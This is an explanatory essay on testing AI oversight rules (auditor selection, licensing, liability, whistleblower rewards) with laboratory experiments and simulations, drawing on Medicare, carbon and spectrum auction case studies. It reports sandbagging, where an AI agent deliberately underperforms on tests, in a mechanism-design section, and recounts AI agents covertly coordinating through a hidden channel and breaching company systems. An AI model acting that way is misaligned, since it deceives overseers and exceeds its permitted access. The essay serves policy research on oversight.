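# Pretesting AI oversight institutions with laboratory experiments and agent-based simulations

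## What it means to test an oversight institution before adopting it

Pretesting means trying out a set of rules in a laboratory or a computer simulation before adopting them. Economists have tested market rules this way for decades. For instance, they ran trial auctions with paid volunteers while the US government was preparing its first radio spectrum auctions in the 1990s. The same methods might work for the rules that governments and companies are now writing to keep artificial intelligence safe, such as compulsory audits, government approval of new models, and liability for damage.

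Economists use "institution" to mean a set of rules that determines who may do what, who learns what, and what follows from each combination of actions. An oversight institution is meant to make AI developers or AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) behave safely. A regulator is an organization, not an institution in this sense, and is only one of the parties to which the rules give powers and duties.

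### Who picks the auditor

On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Illinois will require large developers, from 2028, to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026 text), would impose a similar duty and bar the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in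 each other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results.

In all of these arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor. A public body could instead assign the auditor or do the audit itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers to cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate in September asking for mandatory, independent audits. Their request does not settle which arrangement to use, since supporters of either would call it independent.

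Letting developers choose their auditors gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to go easy on the client, and a ban on payment by results does not remove that reason. But the FRONTIER text also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The very largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier, and the verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had spotted the failure and recommended an adequate fix.

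A little arithmetic shows what the outcome hangs on. Let F be the profit from next year's contract, q the amount by which a critical report lowers the chance of getting that contract, L the value of the license, and p the chance that the regulator finds out about a defect the auditor kept quiet. Silence pays when

qF > pL.

In an invented example, an audit contract is worth $2 million, a critical report cuts the chance of renewal by half, and the auditor's license is worth $20 million. Reporting a defect therefore costs the auditor $1 million on average. If the regulator catches 3% of hidden defects, hiding one costs $600,000 on average, so a purely self-interested auditor hides it. If the regulator catches more than 5%, the same auditor reports it. Assigning auditors to developers sets q to zero, so the auditor gains nothing by hiding a defect. But an auditor whose next assignment does not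 depend on the quality of its work may look less hard for defects, and a developer may be slower to open its systems to an auditor it did not choose.

q and p depend on how developers react to bad news and how auditors expect them to react, so nobody can determine either value from the text of a bill. Real auditors also may not follow the inequality, since some are honest even when it is against their interest and some misjudge small probabilities. Argument alone may therefore not settle the question. A pretest would have some participants play developers with hidden defects and others play auditors. Developers would choose their auditors in some sessions, and a lottery would assign them in the rest. The experimenters would keep everything else the same and count the defects that go unreported. Each version of the rules is called a treatment.

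### What theory supplies

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules on paper. A mechanism is the formal core of an institution. It consists of a list of the actions or messages open to each participant and a formula that turns every combination of them into an outcome. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, each bidder submits one number, and the highest number wins at a price the formula sets. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who writes the blog Knowledge Problem, suggests that an institution differs from a mechanism in that somebody in it has standing to change the rules when circumstances shift. This matters for AI because a rule written for this year's models may fit next year's badly.

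Theorists predict behavior under a mechanism by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Suppose every developer drops auditors who report serious defects, and every auditor therefore keeps quiet. This bad equilibrium can last because a single candid auditor would only lose clients. The same rules may also have a good equilibrium. If investors distrust spotless reports, developers may compete for the strictest auditor, and again no one gains by deviating alone. When both equilibria are possible, theorists often have no firm reason to expect one over the other. One way to find out which arises is to observe people acting under the rules.

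A mechanism is incentive compatible when each participant does best by telling the truth. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, for example, no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris apply the idea to AI in a working paper that Kiesling summarizes, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. One of their cases is sandbagging, in which a capable AI agent deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. An agent can feign less ability than it has, but not more. From this asymmetry they prove a version of the revelation principle: whatever a designer could achieve with an elaborate scheme can also be achieved by asking agents to report their abilities and preferences, with incentives arranged so that honesty pays. This is a strong result about what is possible,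 but it rests on a static model, as they acknowledge, and on a designer whose beliefs about the agents are fixed from the start. Whether actual people, firms or AI agents respond to the incentives as the theorem assumes is an empirical question.

When the participants are too many or too varied for equations of this sort, researchers use agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many separate decision-makers interact, and observe the overall outcome. For example, they could simulate fifty developers, each deciding every month how much to spend on safety after seeing which rivals the regulator has fined, and see whether standards across the industry rise or fall.

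### The wind tunnel and its limit

Economists sometimes describe laboratories and simulations as wind tunnels for institutions. Engineers test a scale model of a wing in a stream of air because they don't trust calculation alone to predict how the wing will behave, and they don't want to find out from a crash. The comparison is apt in one respect, which is that a trial version of an auction or audit regime costs far less than a failure of the real one.

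External validity is the degree to which a test's findings hold in the setting where the institution will operate. Wind tunnel tests work because engineers know when a small model can stand in for a large aircraft. At low speeds, air flows around both in the same pattern if they have the same Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the air's viscosity relative to its density. A model one-tenth the size therefore needs air moving ten times as fast, or else colder or denser air. No one has found an equivalent quantity for institutions. A volunteer with $30 at stake and a company with $30 billion at stake may or may not respond to a fine in the same way, and no formula converts one response into the other.

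The wind tunnel comparison does not hold at all for adaptation, because companies, unlike air, can study a test and change their behavior. They already study regulations and hire lawyers to find the gaps, and they could read a published pretest too. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Hugo Roger Paz (2025) bases a critique of AI regulation on this fact. Paz argues that when a rule attaches heavier duties to "high-risk" systems, firms split or relabel their products to stay under the threshold, shift risk to customers further down the supply chain, and become good at producing paperwork. Compliance rises while the harm moves to where nobody is measuring it. Paz proposes treating each policy as a hypothesis and trying it in agent-based models first, more to expose unintended consequences than to forecast the outcome.

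The diagnosis is plausible, but Paz's white paper is purely conceptual, so it does not show that a simulation would have revealed the evasions it describes. A simulated firm can relabel its product only if the programmer thought of relabeling or gave the firm a way to discover it. Paid volunteers are worth using because they can do things the experimenter did not expect, but they have only an hour or two to find a loophole that a legal department may spend years looking for.

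Trials outside the laboratory narrow this gap. Kiesling describes the Olympic Peninsula demonstration, in which the thermostats and water heaters of more than a hundred households bid for electricity in an automated market that set a new price every few minutes. It ran for a year on a local line with a real capacity limit. Households on the real-time price saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17%. Kiesling takes this as a precedent for governing AI with rules that correct themselves. The precedent is loose, because a water heater cannot conceal information and a meter detects an overloaded line at once, while a dangerous model may show no sign of danger until it has caused harm. The closest equivalent in AI policy is the regulatory sandbox, where a regulator lets firms operate under trial rules.

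### Three kinds of participant

Somebody or something has to make the decisions in a pretest, and the choice determines what kind of result comes out.

The oldest option is to run an experiment with paid participants. The experimenter gives each participant a role and a schedule of payments, so that a "developer" might earn $5 for releasing a product early and lose $12 if an inspection finds it unsafe. Economists call this induced value. Because the experimenter assigns the payoffs, they know the participants' financial goals and can compare their choices with what theory predicts. The experiment records how people behave under two or more versions of the rules. The finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory is usually ordinal, meaning that it ranks one rule above another without claiming by how much.

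When the participants are programmed, the researcher writes the rules by which each simulated developer, auditor or regulator makes decisions, or fits those rules to data. The simulation can then run thousands of times, covering far more combinations of inspection rates and fines than a laboratory could test. It shows what outcomes each combination would produce if participants behaved as assumed. The main uncertainty is whether real developers, auditors and regulators would behave that way.

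The newest option is the language-model participant, a large language model that the researcher prompts with a description of a role and asks for a decision. It costs far less than a volunteer, can process rules written in ordinary legal language, and can give reasons for its choice. Its output looks like laboratory data but may not reflect how people behave. The model may also have been trained on text about the classic experiments and reproduce their published results.

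Language models can stand in for people in a pretest, which is easy to confuse with a second use, testing them as AI agents under rules written for AI agents. In the second use, it doesn't matter whether the models resemble humans, because AI agents are the parties the rules will govern. If a model hides a defect while working as an agent under the proposed rules, that is direct evidence about the rules, at least for that model. The same behavior from a model playing a human executive is only weak evidence about executives.

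### Testing a model and testing the rules around it

A pretest of an oversight institution tests its rules. Researchers vary a rule while keeping the participants as constant as they can, and record what the participants do. This differs from most of what people call AI testing, in which evaluators give a model tasks and record, for example, whether it can find software flaws or whether it deceives its users.

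An oversight regime can fail even when its model tests are excellent, for instance if the developer gives evaluators a weaker model than the one it uses in-house. A subtler problem could arise under the Illinois law. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the audit checks whether they comply with their own standards. A developer who expects a strict audit therefore has a reason to promise less. A laboratory experiment could test for this effect, which model tests cannot detect, by comparing the commitments participants write when they expect an audit with those they write when they don't.

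### What there is to test, and where the law stands

Five kinds of arrangement are candidates for a pretest. As of early December 2026, no US federal statute imposes any of them on the most advanced AI models, but three serious bills are before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

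Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release approval, requiring developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. The European Commission already has such powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A pretest could examine whether having to seek approval makes developers more careful or only more secretive about what they find.

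States have moved before Congress on third-party audits. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations. In Congress, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organizations, while SAFE gives the testing to the government, so the choice between private and public assessors is still unsettled. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the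 bill, noted. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the current bills overrides stronger state laws.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Insurance spreads that cost and gives the insurer a reason to check the developer's precautions. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue. Hashim and colleagues mention no insurance requirement in any of the three main bills.

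Rewards for reporting would pay insiders who disclose violations. Current law and proposals mostly offer protection instead, which makes reporting less risky. Illinois forbids retaliation and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the employee who reported, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The advocacy group AIWI supports a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would cover AI insiders nationwide. An experiment can measure how much a reward adds to the effect of protection and how many false reports it attracts.

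Rules for AI agents cover what the agents may access, who or what monitors them, and what happens when they break a limit. Kiesling recounts how agents in 2026 turned an internal software tool into a hidden channel, coordinated through it for about three months, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's. Companies still mostly set their own rules for agents. The six companies that met with the White House promised to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, for controls that keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways.

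Much of this could still change. When the sponsors of SAFE published their outline on November 19, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing, but it would also leave time for experiments. The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would leave less time, because it gave officials 180 days from enactment to write the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and on the loss of their licenses. Those rules would determine much of what an auditor risks by keeping quiet.

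## How a laboratory test works: the Medicare equipment auction

Vernon Smith shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for his laboratory experiments with markets. In his prize lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, Smith (2002) distinguishes the environment, the institution and behavior. The environment is the set of values that participants attach to the things on offer, which determines how much they could gain by trading. The institution is the set of rules, and behavior is what participants choose to do, given the environment and those rules.

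The experimenter controls the environment and the institution but can only observe the participants' behavior. In an experiment on audit rules, the auditor's profit on a contract and the defects in the product would be part of the environment, while the rule on who picks the auditor would be part of the institution.

### Inducing values

The experimenter can't see how much participants value a good, so she assigns them values, called induced values. Suppose she promises one participant $50 for obtaining a token and tells another that supplying one will cost $20 of her earnings. If they agree on a price of $30, the buyer earns $50 − $30 = $20, the seller earns $30 − $20 = $10, and the trade creates $30 in total. Any price between $20 and $50 would create the same total but divide it differently.

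Because the experimenter chose the buyer's $50 value and the seller's $20 cost, they can also measure how badly a market has failed. If poorly designed rules matched the seller with a buyer for whom the token was worth only $35, the trade would create $15 instead of $30. Efficiency, the value achieved as a share of the highest value possible, would be 50%. In most real markets nobody can calculate this, because buyers' values and sellers' costs are private.

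Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, defended using tokens in place of real goods by arguing that shares, bonds and paper money also have value only because of what their holders can claim in exchange for them.

The method works under certain conditions, and Healy's teaching slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, list the five that Smith gave in 1982. Non-satiation means that participants always prefer more money to less. Saliency means that their earnings depend on what they do, in a way they understand, so a flat fee for showing up doesn't count. Dominance means that the earnings outweigh anything else participants care about during the session, such as the tedium of following the bids. In some of his market experiments, Smith paid participants a commission of five cents per trade to make up for the effort. Privacy means that participants know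 only their own payoffs, so envy, sympathy and the wish to come first don't affect their decisions.

Privacy would need some thought in an experiment on AI developers, because they may care a great deal about coming first. The experimenter would have to pay participants for coming first, so that the strength of that motive is known.

Parallelism is Smith's term for external validity, and no experimental design can guarantee it. Smith argued that calling an experiment unrealistic is pure speculation unless the critic can point to field data that suggest a difference. This standard seems fair for scientists testing a theory, but it is probably too lenient for a government about to adopt a rule, because the public is harmed if the result doesn't hold outside the laboratory. The Medicare equipment auction is a good case to study because economists have tested it in the laboratory and measured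 what happened in the field.

### Medicare's two unusual rules

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, pays for wheelchairs, oxygen equipment, hospital beds and other devices that patients use at home. About a quarter of its members use such equipment each year. Medicare traditionally paid from a fee schedule based largely on list prices from the late 1980s, and it often paid much more than private insurers did (Ji 2021, *Can Competitive Bidding Work in Health Care*). In 2003 Congress authorized the agency that runs the program, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), to set prices by auction instead.

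Suppliers in the CMS auction each named a price at which they would sell. As in an ordinary procurement auction, the agency accepted bids from the lowest upward until the winners could together cover the expected need. But CMS then paid every winner the median of the winning bids, so about half received less than they had asked for. It also let any winner withdraw after seeing the price.

Suppose Medicare wants five wheelchairs, each supplier can provide one, and the five lowest bids come from suppliers whose costs are $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100. If they all bid their costs, the price is the median bid, $80. The suppliers with costs of $60 and $70 make a profit. The supplier with a cost of $80 breaks even, and we assume it delivers. The other two would lose $10 and $20, so they refuse, and Medicare gets three wheelchairs instead of five.

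Medicare could instead have used what economists call an excluded-bid auction, which pays all winners the lowest losing bid and holds them to their offers. If a sixth supplier with a cost of $110 bids that amount and loses, all five winners receive $110 and deliver. Medicare pays $30 more per wheelchair, but no patient goes without one. No supplier gains by misstating its cost, because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it receives, and a supplier that bids below cost to win may have to sell at a loss.

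In the CMS example the suppliers bid honestly, and the shortage came from the median price. The right to withdraw makes the shortage worse because it lets suppliers bid low without risk. The supplier with a cost of $110 would lose the auction if it bid honestly, but by bidding $50 it ensures a place among the winners. If the price is above $110, it sells at a profit, and if not, it withdraws and loses nothing. Its bid still counts toward the median, however. The five lowest bids are now $50, $60, $70, $80 and $90, so the price drops to $70 and only two suppliers deliver.

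If enough suppliers reason this way, the price collapses. Suppose four of the five winning bids are $50. The price is then $50, and it stays there even if one of the four raises its bid, because three bids of $50 remain. These bids are therefore an equilibrium, in which no supplier delivers anything. An oversight rule that let AI developers earn credit for a safety commitment and later drop it without penalty would have a similar weakness.

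### The experiment

The economists Peter Cramton and Brett Katzman had shown in theory that the CMS auction has equilibria of this kind, but it also has others, and theorists could not tell which, if any, real bidders would reach. To find out, Merlob, Plott and Zhang ran the auction with students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of Maryland in October and November 2010, and reported the results in *The CMS Auction*. Cramton, already a public critic of the design, had drawn their attention to it, and a grant to him helped pay for the Maryland sessions. By then CMS had settled its rules and was about to use the prices from its first round in nine metropolitan areas. The experiment came too late to pretest that round, but well before the planned expansion to the rest of the country.

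Merlob and colleagues ran two sessions at Caltech with 12 participants each and two at Maryland with 16 each. Every participant played a supplier with one unit to sell, and a simulated government was buying seven. In each period the computer drew every supplier's cost at random between 100 and 1,000 units of experimental currency, and bids could range from 50 to 1,050. A dollar was worth 300 currency units at Caltech and 125 at Maryland. The researchers deliberately left out most of what makes the real auction complicated, such as suppliers that sell many products and don't know exactly what each will cost.

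The experimenters varied the pricing rule and the withdrawal rule because critics had attacked both. They also varied the number of bidders, whether suppliers could see one another's costs, and whether bidders paid a fee of 50 to place a bid. Five choices with two options each give 32 possible treatments, and they ran the ten they expected to be most informative. Charles Plott had set out the logic of such tests in 1994. Researchers first ask whether a system produces the desired results, then whether it does so for the reasons its designers had in mind, and finally whether it still works when conditions change.

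The table gives averages from Merlob and colleagues for the treatments in which suppliers paid no fee and knew only their own costs. The competitive price is the price at which supply just meets demand. The 12-bidder groups went through the CMS auction twice.

| Price paid to winners | Withdrawal | Bidders | Units bought, of 7 | Price as share of competitive price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
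| Lowest losing bid | No | 12 | 7.00 | 103.9% | 97.7% |
| Lowest losing bid | No | 16 | 7.00 | 100.8% | 94.7% |
| Lowest losing bid | Yes | 12 | 5.83 | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Median winning bid | No | 12 | 7.00 | 88.7% | 97.4% |
| Median winning bid (CMS), first run | Yes | 12 | 4.21 | 69.5% | 56.2% |
| Median winning bid (CMS), second run | Yes | 12 | 2.23 | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| Median winning bid (CMS) | Yes | 16 | 1.72 | 33.4% | 25.3% |

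In the excluded-bid auction, the government got all seven units every time, at close to the competitive price. Under the CMS rules, it fell an average of 2.8 units short in the first run, 4.8 in the second, and 5.3 with 16 bidders. Across 138 periods under those rules, it got everything it wanted in only three and nothing in about one in five.

In the Caltech excluded-bid auctions, 78% of bids were within 30 units, or ten cents, of the supplier's true cost. Under the CMS rules, about one bid in five was at the minimum of 50, and most of these came from suppliers with high costs. The share of minimum bids rose from 12% in the first Caltech run to 26% in the second, which suggests that participants were learning to bid this way.

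Each rule did limited damage on its own. When bids were binding, the government still bought all seven units at the median price, though partly because some suppliers had to sell at a loss. Real suppliers facing such losses could stay out of the auction, which participants in the experiment could not do. When the price was set at the lowest losing bid but bidders could withdraw, the government failed to get about one unit in six. With both rules in place and the same 12 bidders, it failed to get between two-fifths and two-thirds of the units it wanted. Someone reviewing the rules one at a time could easily have underestimated their combined effect.

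Suppliers might also bid low out of spite, because one with no hope of selling can drive down the price for everyone else at no cost to itself. Merlob and colleagues used the bidding fee to check this. A supplier that wants only a free option should stop bidding once the fee exceeds the option's value, but a spiteful supplier might pay it. With the fee in place, the bids at the minimum disappeared, and suppliers with costs above 400 submitted only 7 of 170 possible bids. Merlob and colleagues conclude that the bidders were not malicious. That seems right if malicious means strongly spiteful, but a fee would also deter mildly spiteful bidders. Even with the fee, the government got only 3.75 units on average.

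The fee also allowed a more precise test of theory in the excluded-bid auction. Merlob and colleagues calculated that suppliers with costs above 626 should stay out. In the experiment, 96% of suppliers with costs around 525 entered, but only 22% of those with costs around 650 did.

Despite the many periods, all the evidence comes from four groups of people, and bidders who watch the same prices fall together are not independent observations. Both Caltech groups also went through the treatments in the same order. The excluded-bid auction with withdrawal came last, after three series of CMS auctions, so bidders may have made some of their low bids in it out of habit. Neither problem puts the main ranking in doubt, because the gap between the two designs is very large and appeared at both universities. At Maryland, the CMS auction came straight after the excluded-bid auction and did badly without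 any long period of learning.

### What happened in the field

CMS began paying auction prices in nine metropolitan areas in January 2011 and in 91 more in July 2013. The auctions used the median price and let bidders withdraw. If the laboratory result held in the actual auctions, prices would fall below the market-clearing level and some patients would go without equipment.

Ji tested this with the full record of Medicare claims from 2009 to 2015. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in areas that switched to auction prices with the change over the same months in 271 areas that kept the fee schedule. In simplified form, the equation is

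ln(y) = a + t + ΦD + e.

Here y is the average price, or the share of patients using the equipment, in one area during one half-year. The term a accounts for lasting differences between areas, and t accounts for changes common to all areas, such as a national trend in prescribing. D equals 1 where and when auction prices applied and 0 otherwise, and e is the unexplained remainder. Φ is the effect of switching to auction prices. For prices, the estimate of Φ was about −0.6, which means they fell by about 45%, since exp(−0.6) is about 0.55. The share of patients using the equipment fell by about 11%. These estimates assume that use would have moved in parallel in the two sets of areas without the switch. Ji found no sign of diverging trends beforehand, which supports this assumption.

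A lower price gives patients no reason to want less equipment, so a fall in both price and use suggests that suppliers were providing less than patients wanted. Other patterns also fit a shortage. Patients leaving the hospital were 7.8% less likely to receive equipment within seven days, but only 4.2% less likely within thirty, so some got it late. The fall in use ranged from 5% for oxygen equipment to 23% for walkers.

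The median rule pushed prices below the market-clearing level in the real auctions, as it had in the laboratory, but by much less. Ji obtained the suppliers' bids through a freedom of information request, fitted a model of bidding to 554 auctions, and estimated the shortfall at 6%. In the laboratory, when suppliers knew only their own costs, it was between 30% and 67%.

The experiment was a good guide to which auction would do better, but not to the size of the difference. Much of the laboratory figure follows from the costs the experimenters chose. When 12 suppliers draw costs uniformly between 100 and 1,000, the k-th lowest cost averages 100 + 900k/13. The fourth-lowest, which is the median of seven winners, averages 377, and the eighth-lowest, which sets the price in the excluded-bid auction, averages 654. The median rule would therefore have cut the price by about 42% even if every supplier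 had bid its true cost. Real suppliers' costs appear to have been closer together. In the experiment, the average cost of the seven cheapest suppliers was also about 42% below the competitive price, while Ji's estimates put the equivalent gap in the field at about 21%. Suppliers with very low costs also seem to have bid well above those costs, which narrowed the price gap further.

The field data can't show which rule caused the shortage, or even whether the auction design did. Every area with an auction used both the median price and the right to withdraw, and none used an excluded-bid auction. Ji compares bidding with fixed fees, so the result captures the effect of the whole change, including a large price cut that any competitive auction would probably have brought. Merlob and colleagues also cite reports that CMS could shift the price by adjusting the quantities it credited to suppliers.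 If it did, the early prices were partly the agency's choice.

Ji uses the bidding model to separate the effect of the auction design from other factors, and estimates that a standard auction could have cut spending by 43% compared with the fee schedule without causing a shortage. But the model assumes that suppliers with higher costs always submit higher bids, and in the laboratory experiment many high-cost suppliers bid the minimum. If real suppliers did the same, the model would treat them as low-cost suppliers and understate how much too low the price was. Ji's study is therefore good evidence that equipment became harder to get, but much weaker evidence on whether bids below cost were the reason.

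Economists also disagree about who lost out. In *Getting the Price Right*, Ding, Duggan and Starc (2021) found that the reductions were concentrated among groups for whom the equipment was less clinically appropriate. Ji found that first-time users, who presumably need equipment more, lost out about as much as people replacing an old device. The two studies cover somewhat different products, which may explain part of the difference. They agree closely on prices. The 2025 published version of Ding and colleagues' study, which concentrates on breathing devices for sleep apnea, put the fall at 44.8%. In the 2021 version, they estimated that a 1% lower price makes patients want about 0.27% more equipment, which again suggests that falling demand did not cause the reductions.

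The laboratory experiment compared one auction with another, so it didn't test whether a flawed auction was better than the old fee schedule. The flawed auction clearly did better on spending. American Action Forum's *The 2024 Outlook for CMS' Durable Medical Equipment Competitive Bidding Program* puts the savings at $3.1 billion between 2010 and 2015. A regulator reading a pretest should check whether the treatments include its current arrangement, because a design can perform much worse than the best alternative and still improve on the status quo.

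### Testing before choosing: the carbon allowance auctions

Outside economists tested the Medicare auction rules after officials had chosen them, whereas the states of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) commissioned tests before choosing theirs. RGGI is a carbon market in the northeastern United States in which power plants need an allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The states had agreed to auction at least a quarter of the allowances. According to RGGI's *Auction Design*, a New York state energy authority hired a research team on the states' behalf in March 2007, a year and a half before the first auction.

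The team started with five auction formats, described in the draft report *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues 2007). Two used sealed bids. In the uniform-price version all winners paid the highest losing bid, and in the discriminatory version each winner paid its own bid. In the third, an "English clock" auction, the auctioneer raised the price step by step until buyers wanted no more allowances than were for sale. The fourth added a final sealed-bid round to a clock auction, and the fifth was a "Dutch" auction, in which the price fell until buyers accepted it. The experimenters induced values by giving each participant production capacity that earned a profit only if the participant held enough allowances to run it.

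In this simple setting, all five formats raised similar revenue, close to what theory predicts for honest bidding, according to a 2008 presentation by Holt, Shobe and colleagues, also titled *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*. In the draft report of May 2007, the team leaned toward the clock with a final sealed round for the first sale of each year's allowances. They expected the clock to help buyers discover what allowances were worth and the sealed round to discourage collusion.

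The team then made the environment more realistic by adding a resale market and penalties for emitting without allowances, giving some producers part of their allowances free, and letting some groups of bidders talk to one another. In other sessions it changed demand without warning. Prices tracked the change poorly in the discriminatory auction and better in the uniform-price and clock auctions. Talking helped only some groups collude. In *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits*, Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2009) report that both sealed-bid formats raised more revenue than the clock auction, whether or not bidders could communicate. In a clock auction, bidders can cut their demand in any round to stop the price from rising.

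Of the three auctions, only the uniform-price sealed-bid auction did well on both price tracking and revenue, and Holt and colleagues recommended it in October 2007. They also advised holding sales every quarter, setting a minimum price and capping any one bidder at a third of the allowances. Unlike CMS, they wanted every accepted bid to be a binding contract.

The states adopted the recommended format. They kept the option of switching later to a multi-round ascending auction, which Peter Cramton and others had favored, according to the blog post *RGGI Picks Uniform-Price Sealed-Bid Auction Design*. The first sale took place on September 25, 2008, according to *Pollution permits* (2008). The states' choice shows that officials found the experiments persuasive, but not that sealed bids work better than an ascending auction for carbon allowances in practice, because the states ran no ascending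 auction for comparison.

The research took less than eight months from hiring to final report, slightly longer than the 180 days that the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give officials to write rules for AI verifiers. Finishing early also left Holt, Shobe and colleagues time to respond to objections from supporters of clock auctions. Their April 2008 reply, *Addendum*, reported new findings on clock and sealed-bid auctions five months before the first allowance went on sale.

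## What experiments contributed to the US spectrum auctions

In the 1970s, each of four crowded US airports had a committee of airline representatives that decided which airlines could land when. Every member had to agree to the schedule. In 1979 the economists David Grether, Mark Isaac and Charles Plott tested this arrangement in a study for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines. They ran 23 laboratory committees whose members earned money for the landing slots they obtained. The allocations depended mainly on the default rule, which determined what would happen if a committee failed to agree.

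For example, suppose two airlines share eight slots, and airline A held six of them last season. If last season's schedule continues when the airlines can't agree, A can veto any plan that gives it fewer than six. If deadlock instead leads to a lottery in which each airline expects four, airline B can veto any plan that gives it much less than four. As long as the airlines can't pay each other for slots, the allocation hardly depends on which of them would earn more from an extra one.

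The study tested a governing committee rather than a market, so in one respect it is closer to AI oversight than the later auction experiments. If AI developers had to agree unanimously on a common safety standard, the developer with the least to lose from deadlock would have the most leverage. The outcome could then depend more on whether deadlock meant no standard or a strict one written by a regulator than on what was said in the meetings.

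Grether and his colleagues proposed replacing the committees with slot auctions and a resale market. The government did not adopt the proposal. In 1985 it let airlines keep most of the slots they already held and trade them. But the study influenced other economists. A landing slot is worth little without a matching takeoff slot somewhere else, so in 1982 Stephen Rassenti, Vernon Smith and Robert Bulfin designed an auction in which airlines could bid for combinations of slots. The same problem came up when the government began to sell radio spectrum.

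### The auction design of 1994

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who may use which radio frequencies in the United States. It used to award licenses through hearings, which took years. In 1982 it began holding lotteries, which attracted nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licenses. In August 1993 Congress authorized auctions and gave the FCC a year to begin them. *The Greatest Auction in History* (McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie) describes how the FCC met the deadline with the simultaneous ascending auction, a format no government had used before.

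All the licenses are on sale at once, and bidding proceeds in rounds. After each round the FCC announces the highest bid on each license, and a new bid must beat it by a minimum amount. Bidding stays open on every license until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. A company that finds one license too expensive can therefore switch to a similar one, which it couldn't do if the FCC had already sold the alternatives.

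The format's weakness is that every bidder would like to wait and see what the others will pay. Two auction theorists, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, solved this with an activity rule. Under a 50% rule, a bidder that hopes to win 12 licenses must be the highest bidder or make a new bid on at least six of them in every round. Otherwise, it loses the right to bid on as many as 12 in later rounds.

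The activity requirement has to rise during the auction. Suppose ten licenses are for sale and bidders want 20 in total at current prices. Under a 50% requirement, they need to be active on only ten, so each license can have a single standing bidder and nobody has to raise a bid. Prices then stop rising although demand is still twice the supply. The first auctions started with a 33% requirement, moved to 67% and ended at 100%.

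The first sale, of ten nationwide paging licenses, began on July 25, 1994, took 47 rounds and raised $617 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Jaws Drop Along With Gavel as FCC’s Pager Auction Ends* (1994) reported that this exceeded all predictions. By March 1995, the FCC had sold 99 larger mobile phone licenses for another $7 billion.

One difficulty remained, which economists call the exposure problem. McAfee and colleagues give the example of a bidder that values two licenses at $1 each but $3 together, perhaps because customers want a phone that works in both areas. Suppose it leads on both at $1.40 each when a rival bids $1.80 for one of them. If the bidder gives up that license, it pays $1.40 for the other, which is worth only $1 on its own, and loses 40 cents. If it pays $1.80, it spends $3.20 on a pair worth $3 and loses 20 cents. It will therefore keep bidding even though it can no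 longer make a profit. A cautious bidder may foresee this and never try for the pair, even if it values the pair more than anyone else does.

### What the experimenters did

*Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) reviews how the FCC and its advisers used experiments at several stages, from choosing the rules to running the first auctions. According to the 2017 reprint, the experiments came in after the government had decided to hold auctions and had chosen which licenses to sell and in what order. The auction rules were still undecided, and companies were hiring consultants to argue for rules that would favor them.

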